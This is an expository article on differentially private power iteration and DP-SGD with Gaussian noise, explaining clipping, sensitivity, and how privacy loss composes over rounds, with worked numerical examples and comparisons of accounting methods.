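# Differentially private power iteration and gradient descent with Gaussian noise: privacy loss over rounds and its cost in accuracy

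## Two iterative algorithms and the privacy of a single noisy step

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for computing on personal data. An algorithm meets it if changing any one person's record would barely change the probabilities of its possible outputs. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the definition in 2006, and Google, Apple, Microsoft and the US Census Bureau have since adopted it. The usual way to meet the standard is to add random noise to the algorithm's output. For a single average, adding noise once is enough. But many algorithms read the same data dozens or thousands of times, starting each round from the previous result, and these need noise in every round.

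Two such algorithms are power iteration, which finds the main directions of variation in a table of data, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which trains most machine-learning models. More rounds bring either algorithm closer to its answer but also expose the data more often, so the designer must accept a weaker privacy guarantee or add more noise per round.

### Power iteration and gradient descent

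An eigenvector of a symmetric matrix A is a direction that A stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue λ is the factor by which A stretches it. Power iteration finds the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue by multiplying a starting vector by A, rescaling the result to length 1, and repeating. Each multiplication stretches the vector more along this leading eigenvector than along the others, so the vector gradually turns toward it. In data analysis, A is computed from people's records. Person i has a vector aᵢ of d numbers, and A is the sum of the products aᵢaᵢᵀ over all n people. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the leading eigenvectors of this matrix.

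If three people have the records (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the matrix A has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), with eigenvalues 3 and 1. Multiplying (1, 0) by A three times gives (2, 1), (5, 4) and then (14, 13). Rescaled to length 1, the last vector is (0.73, 0.68), close to the leading eigenvector (0.71, 0.71). In each round, the component along the other eigenvector shrinks by a factor of 1/3, the ratio of the two eigenvalues, relative to the component along the leading one. To find k eigenvectors at once, the algorithm multiplies k vectors by A in each round and then makes them perpendicular to one another.

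Without the first person's record, A becomes the identity matrix, so the vector stays at (1, 0) no matter how many rounds follow. Anyone who knows the other two records can tell from the output whether the first person took part.

SGD adjusts the parameters w of a model to lower its average loss, a measure of how badly the model fits the records. In each round it picks a random batch of records, computes the gradient of the loss on each (the direction of steepest increase), and moves w a small step against the average of these gradients. *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (Chen, Wu and Hong, 2020) gives a toy example with three records, −3, −3 and 9, and a single parameter w, whose loss on record a is ½(w − a)². The gradient on one record is w − a and the average gradient is w − 1, so the best w is the mean, 1. With all three records in every batch and a step size of 0.5, w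 moves from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, halving its distance to 1 each time. With a batch of one, a round that draws the record 9 moves w from 0 to 4.5. An observer who sees both values and knows the step size can recover the record exactly by dividing the change in w, 4.5, by 0.5.

Large models also leak training data, though the leaks are harder to see. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo et al., 2025) cites a large body of work in which attackers extracted exact copies of training data from production language models only by sending queries.

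### Differential privacy as a test between two datasets

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one person's record. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets S and S′ and every event E,

Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ.

The datasets are fixed, and the probabilities come only from the algorithm's randomness. Smaller ε and δ mean stronger privacy. The additive term δ allows rare outcomes whose probability ratio exceeds e^ε, and it must be far below 1/n for the guarantee to be meaningful.

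Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, interpret the definition through a statistical test in which an attacker sees the output and must decide whether it came from S or S′. Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, describe an attacker who knows the algorithm and every record except the one in question. If this attacker accepts a false-alarm rate of α, the chance of a correct detection is at most e^ε·α + δ. For ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and α = 5%, this bound is 13.6%, compared with 5% for someone who guesses without seeing the output.

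A property called post-processing makes the definition usable in long computations. Nothing done to a private output weakens the guarantee, as long as it does not go back to the data. For example, a user may round the output, plot it or feed it into another program.

The privacy loss of an iterative algorithm depends on what counts as its output. Most analyses protect the transcript, which is the full sequence of noisy results from all rounds. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) describes the attacker this implies, who observes every noisy update and also knows the combined contribution of everyone else in each batch. The final result and every intermediate result are functions of the transcript, so they inherit its guarantee by post-processing. A guarantee for the final result alone does not extend to the transcript, since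 noise that hides a record in the last result may leave it exposed in an earlier one. A company that publishes only its finished model keeps the earlier rounds hidden, so its true privacy loss may be smaller than the figure for the transcript. The privacy loss from releasing only the final result is called last-iterate privacy.

### Sensitivity, clipping and one private round

The amount of noise a round needs depends on the sensitivity of the quantity it computes, which is the largest change, in Euclidean length, that one person's record can make to that quantity. A head count has sensitivity 1. A sum of gradients may have no finite sensitivity. In the toy problem at w = 0, for example, a record of 1,000 contributes a gradient of length 1,000. Theoretical work often assumes a known limit on the length of any gradient, but Chen and colleagues note that no such limit is known in advance for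 deep networks and that computing one may be infeasible.

The practical answer is clipping, which shrinks each person's contribution g to a fixed maximum length C:

clip(g) = g · min(1, C/‖g‖).

Clipping leaves a vector shorter than C unchanged and scales a longer one down to length C, so the sensitivity is finite whatever the records contain.

With clipping, each round is nearly the same in the private versions of the two algorithms. The middle column below follows Ertan and van Dijk's statement of DP-SGD, the standard private form of SGD. The right-hand column follows the clipped power iteration in *Gap-free Differentially Private PCA for Gaussian Data* (Ene and Nguyen, 2026), but uses sums instead of averages.

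| | DP-SGD | Noisy power iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Start of round t | parameters w, random batch B of b records | unit vector x, all n records |
| Contribution of person i | gᵢ ← gradient of the loss on record i at w | gᵢ ← aᵢ(aᵢᵀx) |
| Clip | gᵢ ← gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) | gᵢ ← gᵢ · min(1, R/‖gᵢ‖) |
| Sum | G ← sum of gᵢ over B | G ← sum of gᵢ over all n |
| Add noise | G ← G + N(0, σ²C² I) | G ← G + N(0, τ² I) |
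| Update | w ← w − η · G/b | x ← G/‖G‖ |

N(0, s²I) is independent normal noise with standard deviation s in every coordinate, and η is the step size. The power-iteration column uses the fact that A is a sum over people, so Ax is the sum of the vectors aᵢ(aᵢᵀx). In the three-person example with x = (1, 0), the contributions are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0). With R = 1, clipping shortens the first to (0.71, 0.71), so the sum before noise is (1.71, 0.71) instead of the exact product (2, 1). Ene and Nguyen divide the sum by n before adding noise, which shrinks both sensitivity and noise by a factor of n. Rescaling to unit length makes the two forms equivalent.

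Noise with a standard deviation of 1 would obscure a sum over three people. The noise depends on the clipping bound and not on n, so it stays the same for a million people, while the sum can be hundreds of thousands of times larger. Privacy therefore reduces accuracy less on large datasets.

### The exact privacy of one Gaussian step

Adding normally distributed noise in proportion to the sensitivity is called the Gaussian mechanism, and the noise multiplier σ is the ratio of the noise's standard deviation to the sensitivity bound. The worst case for privacy is a pair of neighbouring datasets whose sums differ by exactly the sensitivity. An attacker who knows everyone else's contributions subtracts them from the noisy sum. What remains is either pure noise or noise plus one known vector. Normal noise looks the same in every direction, so only the component along that vector helps to tell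 the two cases apart. Measured in units of the noise, the attacker's problem is to decide from a single draw whether it came from N(0, 1) or from N(μ, 1), where

μ = sensitivity / standard deviation of the noise = 1/σ.

Dong and colleagues call a mechanism μ-Gaussian differentially private if distinguishing its outputs on neighbouring datasets is at least as hard as distinguishing N(0, 1) from N(μ, 1) based on a single draw. The privacy of a noisy step does not depend on the dimension d, but its accuracy does, because noise of standard deviation σC in each of d coordinates has a length of about σC√d.

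The values of ε and δ follow from μ in a few lines. At a point y, the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities is μy − μ²/2. This logarithm is the privacy loss at y, and it exceeds ε exactly when y is above ε/μ + μ/2. That region is the event on which the definition is hardest to satisfy. Its probability is Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) under N(μ, 1) and Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2) under N(0, 1), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The smallest δ that satisfies the definition is therefore

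δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

When μ = 1, meaning the noise's standard deviation equals the sensitivity, and ε = 4.4, the first term is Φ(−3.9) = 4.81 × 10⁻⁵. The second is e^4.4 · Φ(−4.9) = 81.5 × 4.79 × 10⁻⁷ = 3.90 × 10⁻⁵. The difference is 0.91 × 10⁻⁵, which is below 10⁻⁵, so one step with μ = 1 is (4.4, 10⁻⁵)-differentially private. At the same δ, Kulynych and Honkela list ε = 2 for μ = 0.5 and ε = 10 for μ = 2.

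Older work used a simpler rule for ε below 1, which sets the standard deviation to the sensitivity times √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, proved that the exact formula is both necessary and sufficient, and traced the older rule's excess noise to two steps in the usual proof. The proof keeps only the first of the formula's two terms, which in the example above would overstate δ by a factor of five, and then replaces that term with a looser upper bound. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the old rule gives noise of 9.7 times the sensitivity, but about 7.0 times is enough. In Balle and Wang's experiments, exact calibration removed at least a third of the noise variance. They also show that the old rule cannot be extended to large ε, because its noise falls as 1/ε while the noise required falls no faster than 1/√ε.

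A single pair (ε, δ) describes the protection at μ = 1 poorly. With μ = 1, an attacker with a false-alarm rate of 5% detects the record at most 26% of the time. Someone told only that ε = 4.4 and δ = 10⁻⁵ would have to allow for a detection rate of almost 99% at the same false-alarm rate. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) argue for reasons like this, in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, that developers should report μ. An attacker's relative advantage is larger when false alarms are rarer. According to Kulynych and Honkela, at μ = 1 and a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, the best attack detects a record about 18 times as often as it raises a false alarm, which is still under 2% of the time.

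Dong and colleagues call μ = 1 "borderline private", while Pillutla and colleagues call it "reasonably good". At μ = 3 the privacy is clearly weak, since an attacker can keep both kinds of error down to 7%.

### What one person can change

The sensitivity depends on how the neighbouring datasets differ. If one has an extra record, the two sums differ by one clipped vector, and the sensitivity is C. If one record replaces another, the sensitivity is 2C, because the old and new clipped vectors may point in opposite directions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) gives "unbounded" as another name for the add/remove rule, because the size of the dataset varies, and "bounded" for replacement. It also lists a third rule, zero-out, which replaces a real record with a blank one that contributes nothing. Zero-out keeps the sensitivity at C and the size of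 the dataset fixed, which simplifies some proofs.

With the noise held fixed, moving from add/remove to replacement doubles μ. A step with μ = 1 and ε = 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵ becomes a step with μ = 2 and ε = 10 at the same δ, although the algorithm is unchanged. Keeping the original μ and ε under replacement requires twice the noise. When only ε and δ are known, *Beyond Membership* (2025) cites a general conversion to 2ε and (1 + e^ε)δ, but calls it loose. For the Gaussian step above, the conversion turns (4.4, 10⁻⁵) into ε = 8.8 with δ = 8.2 × 10⁻⁴, whereas the exact formula with μ = 2 gives δ = 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ at the same ε, about a seventh as large. A published ε therefore means little unless one knows which rule it assumes. Analyses of DP-SGD with randomly drawn batches mostly use add/remove. Ene and Nguyen use replacement, so their sensitivity is 2R for the sum, or 2R/n for the average.

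For matrices, we must also specify how much of the matrix belongs to one person. *The Noisy Power Method* (Hardt and Price, 2015) mainly treats two matrices as neighbours if they differ in one entry, by at most 1. This might suit a table of film ratings in which each rating, not each viewer, needs protection. Changing the entry in row i and column j changes only coordinate i of the product Ax, by at most the absolute value of the j-th coordinate of x. Hardt and Price therefore scale the noise to the largest coordinate of the current vector in absolute value. For a unit vector, this is between 1/√d and 1, and it stays small when the matrix has low coherence, meaning that its singular vectors do not align strongly with single records or coordinates.

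If a row holds everything about a person, the whole row needs protection. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Preconditioned Power Iteration Method for Principal Component Analysis*, assume that every row has Euclidean length at most 1 and define neighbouring datasets as differing in one replaced row. Replacing row a with row b changes A by bbᵀ − aaᵀ, a matrix that never lengthens a vector, so the exact product Ax has sensitivity 1 even without clipping. Hardt and Price treat a more general case, in which A may change by any matrix with that property. Clipping at R gives a sensitivity bound of 2R, so it reduces the noise here only if R is below one half. When records have no length limit, as with the normally distributed records that Ene and Nguyen study, clipping makes the sensitivity finite.

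A third model limits the sum of the absolute values of the change to a row, where the second limits its Euclidean length. These limits can differ greatly in high dimensions. A row of d entries, each equal to 1/√d, has length 1, but its absolute values add up to √d, which is 100 when d is 10,000. A guarantee for changes whose absolute values add up to at most 1 does not cover a person with such a row. Le and colleagues calculate that extending the guarantee to all rows of length 1 multiplies the squared error by d. The error grows even more if the original guarantee protects only single entries. Replacing a row can take 2d single-entry changes, d to set every entry to zero and d to fill in the new values, so ε per entry must shrink in proportion to d and the squared error bound grows by a factor proportional to d². A more careful analysis would save one factor of d. Two papers on private PCA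 can therefore report the same ε and similar errors even though their algorithms protect people to very different degrees.

### The bias that clipping causes

Noise and clipping both reduce accuracy, but the noise has mean zero, so its effects partly cancel over many rounds, while clipping errs in the same direction each time. *Bias-Aware Minimisation* (2023) proves that the bias of a private gradient estimate comes from clipping alone.

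The toy dataset of −3, −3 and 9 shows how clipping biases the result. At the optimum, w = 1, the three gradients are 4, 4 and −8, which sum to zero. Clipped to C = 1, they become 1, 1 and −1, with an average of 1/3, so the algorithm moves away from the optimum. It comes to rest at w = −2.5, where the clipped gradients are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. This is close to the two records at −3 because clipping has removed most of the influence of the record at 9. In this example the resting point is C/2 − 3 for every C up to 8. A bound of 4 gives w = −1, and the bias doesn't vanish until C reaches 8. The noise in each round has standard deviation σC, so it is then eight times as large as at C = 1. *Differentially Private SGD Without Clipping Bias* (2023) describes the same tradeoff in general, with a smaller bound reducing noise but increasing bias. Its remedy, error feedback, carries the part that clipping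 removed into later rounds.

A second example from Chen and colleagues has two records, −3 and 3, again with C = 1. For any w between −2 and 2, the clipped gradients are 1 and −1. These cancel, so the algorithm stalls at any point in that range.

How much this matters in practice is less settled. Chen and colleagues prove that if the gradients are symmetrically distributed around their average, the clipped average still points, in expectation, towards lower loss, because clipping affects both sides equally. On two real datasets, they found that the gradients soon became roughly symmetric during training, which would explain why DP-SGD often works well with small clipping bounds. But the progress their theorem guarantees is proportional to the probability that a single gradient lies within C/4 of the average, and that probability is zero in the second example, even though its gradients are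 symmetric. *DP-SGD with weight clipping* (2023), however, reports that on two datasets the gap between the true average gradient and the clipped one grew during training, and the model settled at a point other than the real optimum. Symmetry reduces the bias, but practitioners cannot rely on it to remove the bias on a given dataset.

In power iteration, the same bias keeps a clipped round from multiplying exactly by A. In the three-person example, the clipped sum (1.71, 0.71) points about four degrees away from the exact product (2, 1). Recent algorithms avoid the problem by choosing R large enough that, with high probability, no contribution reaches it. For normally distributed records whose covariance matrix has eigenvalues no larger than Λ, Ene and Nguyen take R to be about Λ√d, up to logarithmic factors. Each round on data that fit the assumption is then an exact multiplication by A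 plus Gaussian noise, and clipping is needed only to guarantee privacy on data that don't.

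## How privacy loss adds up over many rounds

A single noisy round with noise multiplier σ has a privacy loss of μ = 1/σ. Power iteration and gradient descent run T such rounds on the same people's data, and the transcript of all T rounds reveals more than any one of them. Composition rules give the total privacy loss and are simplest when every round uses all n records.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

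The T questions in an iterative algorithm can't all be written down in advance, because later questions depend on earlier noisy answers. The second round of power iteration, for example, multiplies A by the noisy vector from the first. The questions therefore vary between runs along with the noise, so composition rules for these algorithms must be adaptive. Dong and colleagues treat each round as a mechanism with two inputs, the dataset and the list of earlier outputs, and require the round's privacy guarantee to hold for every possible list.

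Clipped rounds with Gaussian noise meet this requirement because the attacker also sees the earlier outputs. Those outputs determine x, so x is the same for both neighbouring datasets, and the two sums differ only in one person's clipped contribution. Ene and Nguyen base their privacy proof for power iteration on this step. They hold all earlier noisy outputs fixed, so each round has the same sensitivity bound as a single private step.

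The argument fails if the algorithm adds noise only to what it publishes and starts the next round from the exact sum. In the earlier example, the records are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), with R = 1 and a start at (1, 0). With all three people, the exact first result points along (0.92, 0.38), and the clipped sum in the second round is (1.63, 1.09). Without the first person, both the first result and the second sum are (1, 0). The second-round sums differ by a vector of length 1.26, which exceeds the maximum length of 1 for a single clipped contribution because the first person also changes what the other two contribute. Noise scaled to a sensitivity of 1 would therefore be too small.

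The scale of the noise may also depend on earlier outputs. Koskela, Seif and Goldsmith (2025), in *On the Price of Differential Privacy for Spectral Clustering*, use noisy power iteration to split a network into two communities while protecting the privacy of each link. Like Hardt and Price, they scale the noise in every round to the largest absolute coordinate of the current vector, but they add one over the number of nodes to this value. The standard deviation of the noise changes from round to round, but the noise multiplier σ stays the same, so every round has the same privacy loss.

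### Basic and advanced composition

The probability of a whole transcript is a product with one factor per round. The privacy loss is the logarithm of a ratio of two such probabilities, so the losses from the rounds add up. Basic composition adds the upper bounds on these losses, so if every round is (ε₀, δ₀)-differentially private, T rounds together are (Tε₀, Tδ₀)-differentially private.

We can compare all the methods on one example, with σ = 100, T = 10,000 rounds and a total δ of 10⁻⁵. Basic composition divides δ equally among the rounds, so each gets δ₀ = 10⁻⁹. At that δ₀, the exact formula for a Gaussian step with μ = 0.01 gives ε₀ = 0.0489 per round. Over 10,000 rounds, the total is ε = 489, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

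Basic composition assumes that every round leaks as much as it possibly can, always in the attacker's favour. In fact the loss of a round is sometimes positive and sometimes negative. If it always lies between −ε₀ and ε₀, its average is at most ε₀²/2, which is far smaller than ε₀ when ε₀ is small. Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan used this in 2010 to prove the advanced composition theorem. In the form that Steinke (2022) gives in an introductory chapter on composition, T rounds are (ε, Tδ₀ + δ′)-differentially private with

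ε = ε₀ √(2T ln(1/δ′)) + Tε₀²/2.

The first term accounts for chance fluctuations in the privacy loss, which grow as √T, and the second for the average loss, which grows as T. When δ′ is near 10⁻⁵, the first term dominates as long as ε₀√T is well below 10. In the example, splitting δ equally between the rounds and δ′ gives ε₀ = 0.0501. The two terms are then 24.8 and 12.6, so ε is about 37.

The total ε also depends on how δ is divided. In *Adaptive Power Iteration Method for Differentially Private PCA*, Nguyen, Ene and Nguyen (2026) use advanced composition to calibrate the noise in a private power iteration, and they split δ into T + 1 equal shares, one for each round and one for δ′. That split would raise ε in the example to about 43.

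With few rounds, advanced composition can give a worse bound than basic composition. Dong and colleagues consider ten rounds, each with ε₀ = 1/√10 ≈ 0.316 and δ₀ = 0. Basic composition gives ε = 3.16. At δ = 0.001, the advanced formula gives 4.2, and the smallest ε that holds is 2.89. Dong and colleagues cite a proof by Jack Murtagh and Salil Vadhan that computing this smallest ε is #P-hard when ε and δ differ between rounds, which puts it among counting problems thought to be harder than the NP problems. Murtagh and Vadhan also gave an approximation algorithm whose running time grows as the cube of the number of rounds.

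Even the best possible composition theorem for (ε₀, δ₀) pairs gives ε of about 34 for 10,000 rounds with ε₀ = 0.0501. Most of the overestimate arises before composition, when the analyst replaces the exact description of a Gaussian round with a single pair. The pair (0.0501, 5 × 10⁻¹⁰) also describes mechanisms that leak far more than Gaussian noise does, and the composed bound must hold for those mechanisms too.

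### Rényi and zero-concentrated differential privacy

Two later definitions describe a round in a way that loses less. Rényi differential privacy, which Ilya Mironov introduced in 2017, limits the moments of the probability ratio. For an order α above 1, the Rényi divergence between two output distributions P and Q is

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E[(P(y)/Q(y))^α], with y drawn from Q.

A mechanism's Rényi loss at order α is the largest Rényi divergence of that order between its output distributions on any two neighbouring datasets. Higher orders give more weight to rare outputs that reveal a lot about one person. For two normal distributions with variance 1 and means μ apart, the divergence is αμ²/2.

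These losses add over rounds. The ratio for a transcript is the product of the ratios for each round. Given any history, the expected α-th power of the last round's ratio is at most a known constant, so we can take that constant out of the expectation and repeat the step for the previous round. Taking the logarithm turns the product of these constants into a sum, so the Rényi loss at order α after T Gaussian rounds is at most αT/(2σ²).

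Zero-concentrated differential privacy, which Mark Bun and Thomas Steinke introduced in 2016, replaces the list of orders with one number. A mechanism satisfies it with parameter ρ if its Rényi loss is at most ρα at every order. A Gaussian round has ρ = 1/(2σ²), and T rounds have ρ = T/(2σ²). In the example each round contributes 0.00005 and the total is 0.5. The usual conversion, which Steinke derives, is

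ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)),

which gives 0.5 + 4.80 = 5.30. The conversion uses the moments to bound how often a large loss can occur, and such bounds always overshoot somewhat. A sharper conversion in the same chapter gives 4.73.

### Gaussian differential privacy adds squared shifts

The remaining excess disappears if one analyses the attacker's test over the whole transcript directly. In the worst case, one person's contribution shifts every noisy sum by the full clipping bound. The attacker reduces each sum to a single number, as in the one-round test, and ends up with T numbers y₁, …, y_T. Each is a normal draw with variance 1, and its mean is 0 without the person and 1/σ with the person. The logarithm of the ratio between the two joint densities is

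(1/σ) · (y₁ + … + y_T) − T/(2σ²).

The data enter only through the sum of the y's, so the best test uses nothing else. This sum has a mean of 0 or T/σ and a standard deviation of √T. Dividing it by √T leaves the attacker with one draw from either N(0, 1) or N(√T/σ, 1). By definition, the total loss is

μ_total = √T/σ.

The same calculation works for unequal shifts μ₁, …, μ_T. The best test weights each y by its shift, and the total is the square root of μ₁² + … + μ_T². This is the length of the vector whose coordinates are the shifts, and only that length matters, as in a single round. Dong and colleagues prove that the result also covers adaptive rounds, and that no smaller total holds in general.

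In the example, μ_total = 100/100 = 1, and the exact conversion gives ε = 4.38. The table compares the methods, and its last column gives the noise multiplier needed to certify ε = 4.38 with each one.

| Method | What adds up over the rounds | ε for σ = 100 | σ needed for ε = 4.38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | ε₀ and δ₀ | 489 | about 9,000 |
| Advanced composition | average losses, plus a √T term for fluctuations | 37 | about 570 |
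| Rényi or zero-concentrated, usual conversion | ρ = 1/(2σ²) | 5.30 | 119 |
| Rényi or zero-concentrated, sharper conversion | ρ = 1/(2σ²) | 4.73 | 107 |
| Gaussian differential privacy | μ² = 1/σ² | 4.38 | 100 |

The algorithm and its noise are the same in every row of the third column. An analyst who used basic composition would add ninety times as much noise as the guarantee requires.

Published formulas often overstate the noise required by a smaller factor. Ene and Nguyen derive σ = 2√(T ln(1/δ))/ε by adding up Rényi losses, and Koskela and colleagues state the same rule. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it sets σ to 6.8√T, while the exact formula gives only 3.7√T. The difference doesn't affect theorems that ignore constant factors, but it nearly doubles the noise in an actual run. Koskela and colleagues use the exact formula in their experiments. For the eight rounds they run on artificial networks,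 the switch would lower σ from 19.2 to 10.6 at the same ε and δ.

For a fixed privacy budget μ, the noise multiplier must be σ = √T/μ, so four times as many rounds require twice as much noise in each. Whether this hurts accuracy depends on whether the rounds repeat the same query. If all T rounds did, averaging the answers would divide the noise by √T and cancel the increase exactly. An iterative algorithm uses a new query in each round, so it cannot simply average the answers.

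The total √T/σ is an upper limit on the privacy loss of the most exposed person. Someone whose gradient never exceeds half the clipping bound shifts each sum by at most half as much, so their loss in the example is at most 0.5 instead of 1.

The Gaussian description is useful even when individual rounds add another kind of noise. Dong and colleagues prove a central limit theorem for privacy, which shows that the composition of many rounds with small losses approaches Gaussian differential privacy. For T identical rounds with ε₀ = μ/√T and δ₀ = 0, the approximation changes the attacker's two error rates by at most a constant divided by T. The constant is near 0.1 in their simulations for μ = 1. With ten rounds, the approximation is already within 0.013. Their bound for more general rounds shrinks only as 1/√T, which is about 0.14 for 50 rounds and too coarse to certify a small δ. The theorem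 also requires each round to contribute only a small share of the total privacy loss. *Infinitely divisible privacy and beyond I* (2025) looks for other standard distributions that could be used in place of the Gaussian.

### Privacy loss distributions and numerical accountants

Another way to reach the exact total is to follow the full probability distribution of the privacy loss. Draw an output y from P and compute L = ln(P(y)/Q(y)). The distribution of L is the privacy loss distribution, and it determines δ for every ε:

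δ(ε) = E[max(0, 1 − e^(ε − L))].

For a Gaussian round, the privacy loss L is normally distributed with mean μ²/2 and standard deviation μ. In the example, one round has a mean loss of 0.00005 and a standard deviation of 0.01. Over 10,000 rounds, the means add to 0.5, while the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of rounds, to 1. The example's ε of 4.38 is 3.88 standard deviations above the mean. Basic composition instead adds 10,000 losses of 0.0489, which treats every round's loss as almost five standard deviations above its mean.

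The distribution of a sum of independent losses is the convolution of their distributions. To convolve two distributions, multiply the probabilities of every pair of losses, one from each distribution, and add the products for pairs with the same total. Adaptive rounds are not independent, so Koskela and colleagues use a known method to handle the dependence. For each round, they find a pair of distributions that is at least as easy to tell apart as the round's outputs on any two neighbouring datasets, whatever the earlier rounds produced. They then compose these pairs, which are independent. For Gaussian rounds, the pair is N(0, σ²) and N(1, σ²), and composing T of these pairs again gives μ = √T/σ.

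When the losses are not normal, their convolution usually has no closed formula, so an accountant program computes it numerically. The program puts the distribution of L on a grid of equally spaced values and applies the fast Fourier transform (FFT). It then raises each transformed value to the power T, which is equivalent to a T-fold convolution and takes barely more work for 10,000 identical rounds than for two. The program applies the inverse transform to get the distribution of the total loss and computes δ from it.

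This procedure introduces three errors. The grid has finite width, so the program cuts off the extreme tails. Rounding each loss to a grid point shifts it slightly. The FFT treats the grid as a circle, so probability that should lie beyond one end reappears at the other. In the example, a grid for the total that runs from −10 to 11 would leave less than 10⁻²⁴ of the probability outside. Rounding needs more care because it happens in every round. If the grid points are 0.0001 apart, always rounding up could add as much as 1 to the total loss over 10,000 rounds. Independent rounding errors that average zero would typically change the total by less than 0.01.

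An accountant's result is a guarantee only if it includes limits on these errors. *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT* (2019) bounds the wrap-around error with the moments of the privacy loss, which Rényi differential privacy also uses. *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* (Koskela and Honkela, 2021) extends the method to rounds that differ from one another. Its error analysis covers all the parameters of the algorithm, so a user can choose the accuracy and then the grid. *Analysis of Shuffling Beyond Pure Local Differential Privacy* (2026) derives computable limits on all three errors for the setting where people randomise their own data before a shuffler mixes the reports.

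These programs are unnecessary for Gaussian rounds on the full dataset, because the exact formula applies. They matter when each round draws a random batch, because the privacy loss of a round is then no longer normally distributed. The moments accountant, an earlier program for that case, tracked moments of the loss instead of its whole distribution. Koskela and Honkela report that FFT accountants give tighter bounds than Rényi accountants.

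### Uneven noise and privacy filters

Since squared shifts add, the rounds need not all have the same noise. With multipliers σ₁, …, σ_T, the total loss satisfies

μ_total² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + … + 1/σ_T².

Any schedule with the same sum gives the same privacy. In the example, the sum is 1. Doubling σ to 200 for the first 5,000 rounds uses 0.125 of it, leaving 0.875 for the other 5,000 rounds, where σ can fall from 100 to 76. This schedule suits an algorithm whose early answers can be rough but whose late ones must be precise.

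The rounds may also differ in what they compute. Koskela and colleagues tested their clustering method on a network of 1,490 political blogs and found that only some random starting vectors led to the eigenvector they wanted. They added a step before three rounds of power iteration that releases the whole matrix with noise and takes a starting vector from it. The four steps count as four Gaussian rounds, so at a fixed μ, the extra step raises σ in all four by a factor of √(4/3), or about 15%.

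The composition theorem assumes that the analyst fixes every σ_t before the run. An analyst might prefer to choose the noise during the run, for example by lowering it once progress stalls. Ryan Rogers, Aaron Roth, Jonathan Ullman and Salil Vadhan introduced privacy filters for this purpose in 2016. Before each round, a filter adds the proposed 1/σ_t² to the total from earlier rounds, and it ends the run if the sum would exceed a preset privacy budget of μ². Adam Smith and Abhradeep Thakurta proved in 2022 that, for Gaussian differential privacy, a filter allows the same total as a schedule fixed in advance.

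To see why, let X(s) be a Brownian motion, a continuous random walk whose variance grows by 1 per unit of time s. It drifts upward at a rate of 1 if the person is in the data and has no drift otherwise. Over an interval of length 1/σ_t², the path's change divided by the interval's length is a normal draw with standard deviation σ_t and a mean of 0 or 1, which is exactly what an attacker learns from a round with multiplier σ_t. Running the rounds is therefore like reading the path piece by piece, and the analyst may choose the length of each piece after seeing the previous ones. As long as the pieces end by time μ², they contain no more information than the whole path up to that time. The path's endpoint is normal with variance μ² and a mean of 0 or μ², so the two cases are μ standard deviations apart.

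Suppose an analyst with a budget of μ = 1 has used 0.6 of μ² by running 6,000 rounds at σ = 100. The remaining 0.4 allows another 4,000 rounds at σ = 100, 1,000 rounds at σ = 50, or a single round at σ = 1.6. The choice may depend on the noisy outputs so far, but not on anything else computed from the data, such as the exact training loss. If the analyst looks at the results and stops at 0.6, the guarantee remains the preset μ = 1 and does not automatically improve to μ = √0.6 = 0.77.

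### Repeated passes or disjoint batches

An algorithm can avoid composition by using each person's record only once. It divides the n records into T batches of n/T and uses a different batch in each round. Given the earlier outputs, a batch without the person's record produces the same distribution of results on both neighbouring datasets, so it adds nothing to the loss. Later rounds start from a vector that the person's record has influenced, but only through a noisy output, so post-processing covers them. The total loss is that of one round, μ = 1/σ.

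Smaller batches make the noise in each average larger, because the noise is divided by a smaller number of people. The table compares the two designs for clipping bound C, when neighbouring datasets differ by one added or blanked-out record. The figures assume n = 1,000,000, T = 10,000 and μ = 1.

| | All n records in every round | One pass over T disjoint batches |
|---|---|---|
| Records per round | n = 1,000,000 | n/T = 100 |
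| Rounds that use one person | T = 10,000 | 1 |
| Noise multiplier σ | √T/μ = 100 | 1/μ = 1 |
| Noise in each average | √T · C/(μn) = 0.0001C | T · C/(μn) = 0.01C |
| Contributions computed in total | Tn = 10 billion | n = 1 million |

Using all n records in each of T rounds, instead of splitting them into disjoint batches, makes the noise in each average √T times smaller but takes T times as much computation. With 10,000 rounds, the noise is 100 times smaller. Düngler and Sanyal (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Adaptive Private k-PCA*, use disjoint batches for a private version of Oja's algorithm, which is related to power iteration but adds a small multiple of each batch's product to the current vectors instead of replacing them. If neighbouring datasets differ by the replacement of one record, their noise in each average is 2R√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · T/(nε), which is proportional to T/n. Ene and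 Nguyen, who use all n records in every round, need noise proportional to √T/n. The difference is modest when few rounds are enough. Düngler and Sanyal need a number of rounds proportional to the largest eigenvalue divided by the eigengap, times log n. If that comes to 100 rounds, their noise per round is about ten times what they would need if they used all the records in every round.

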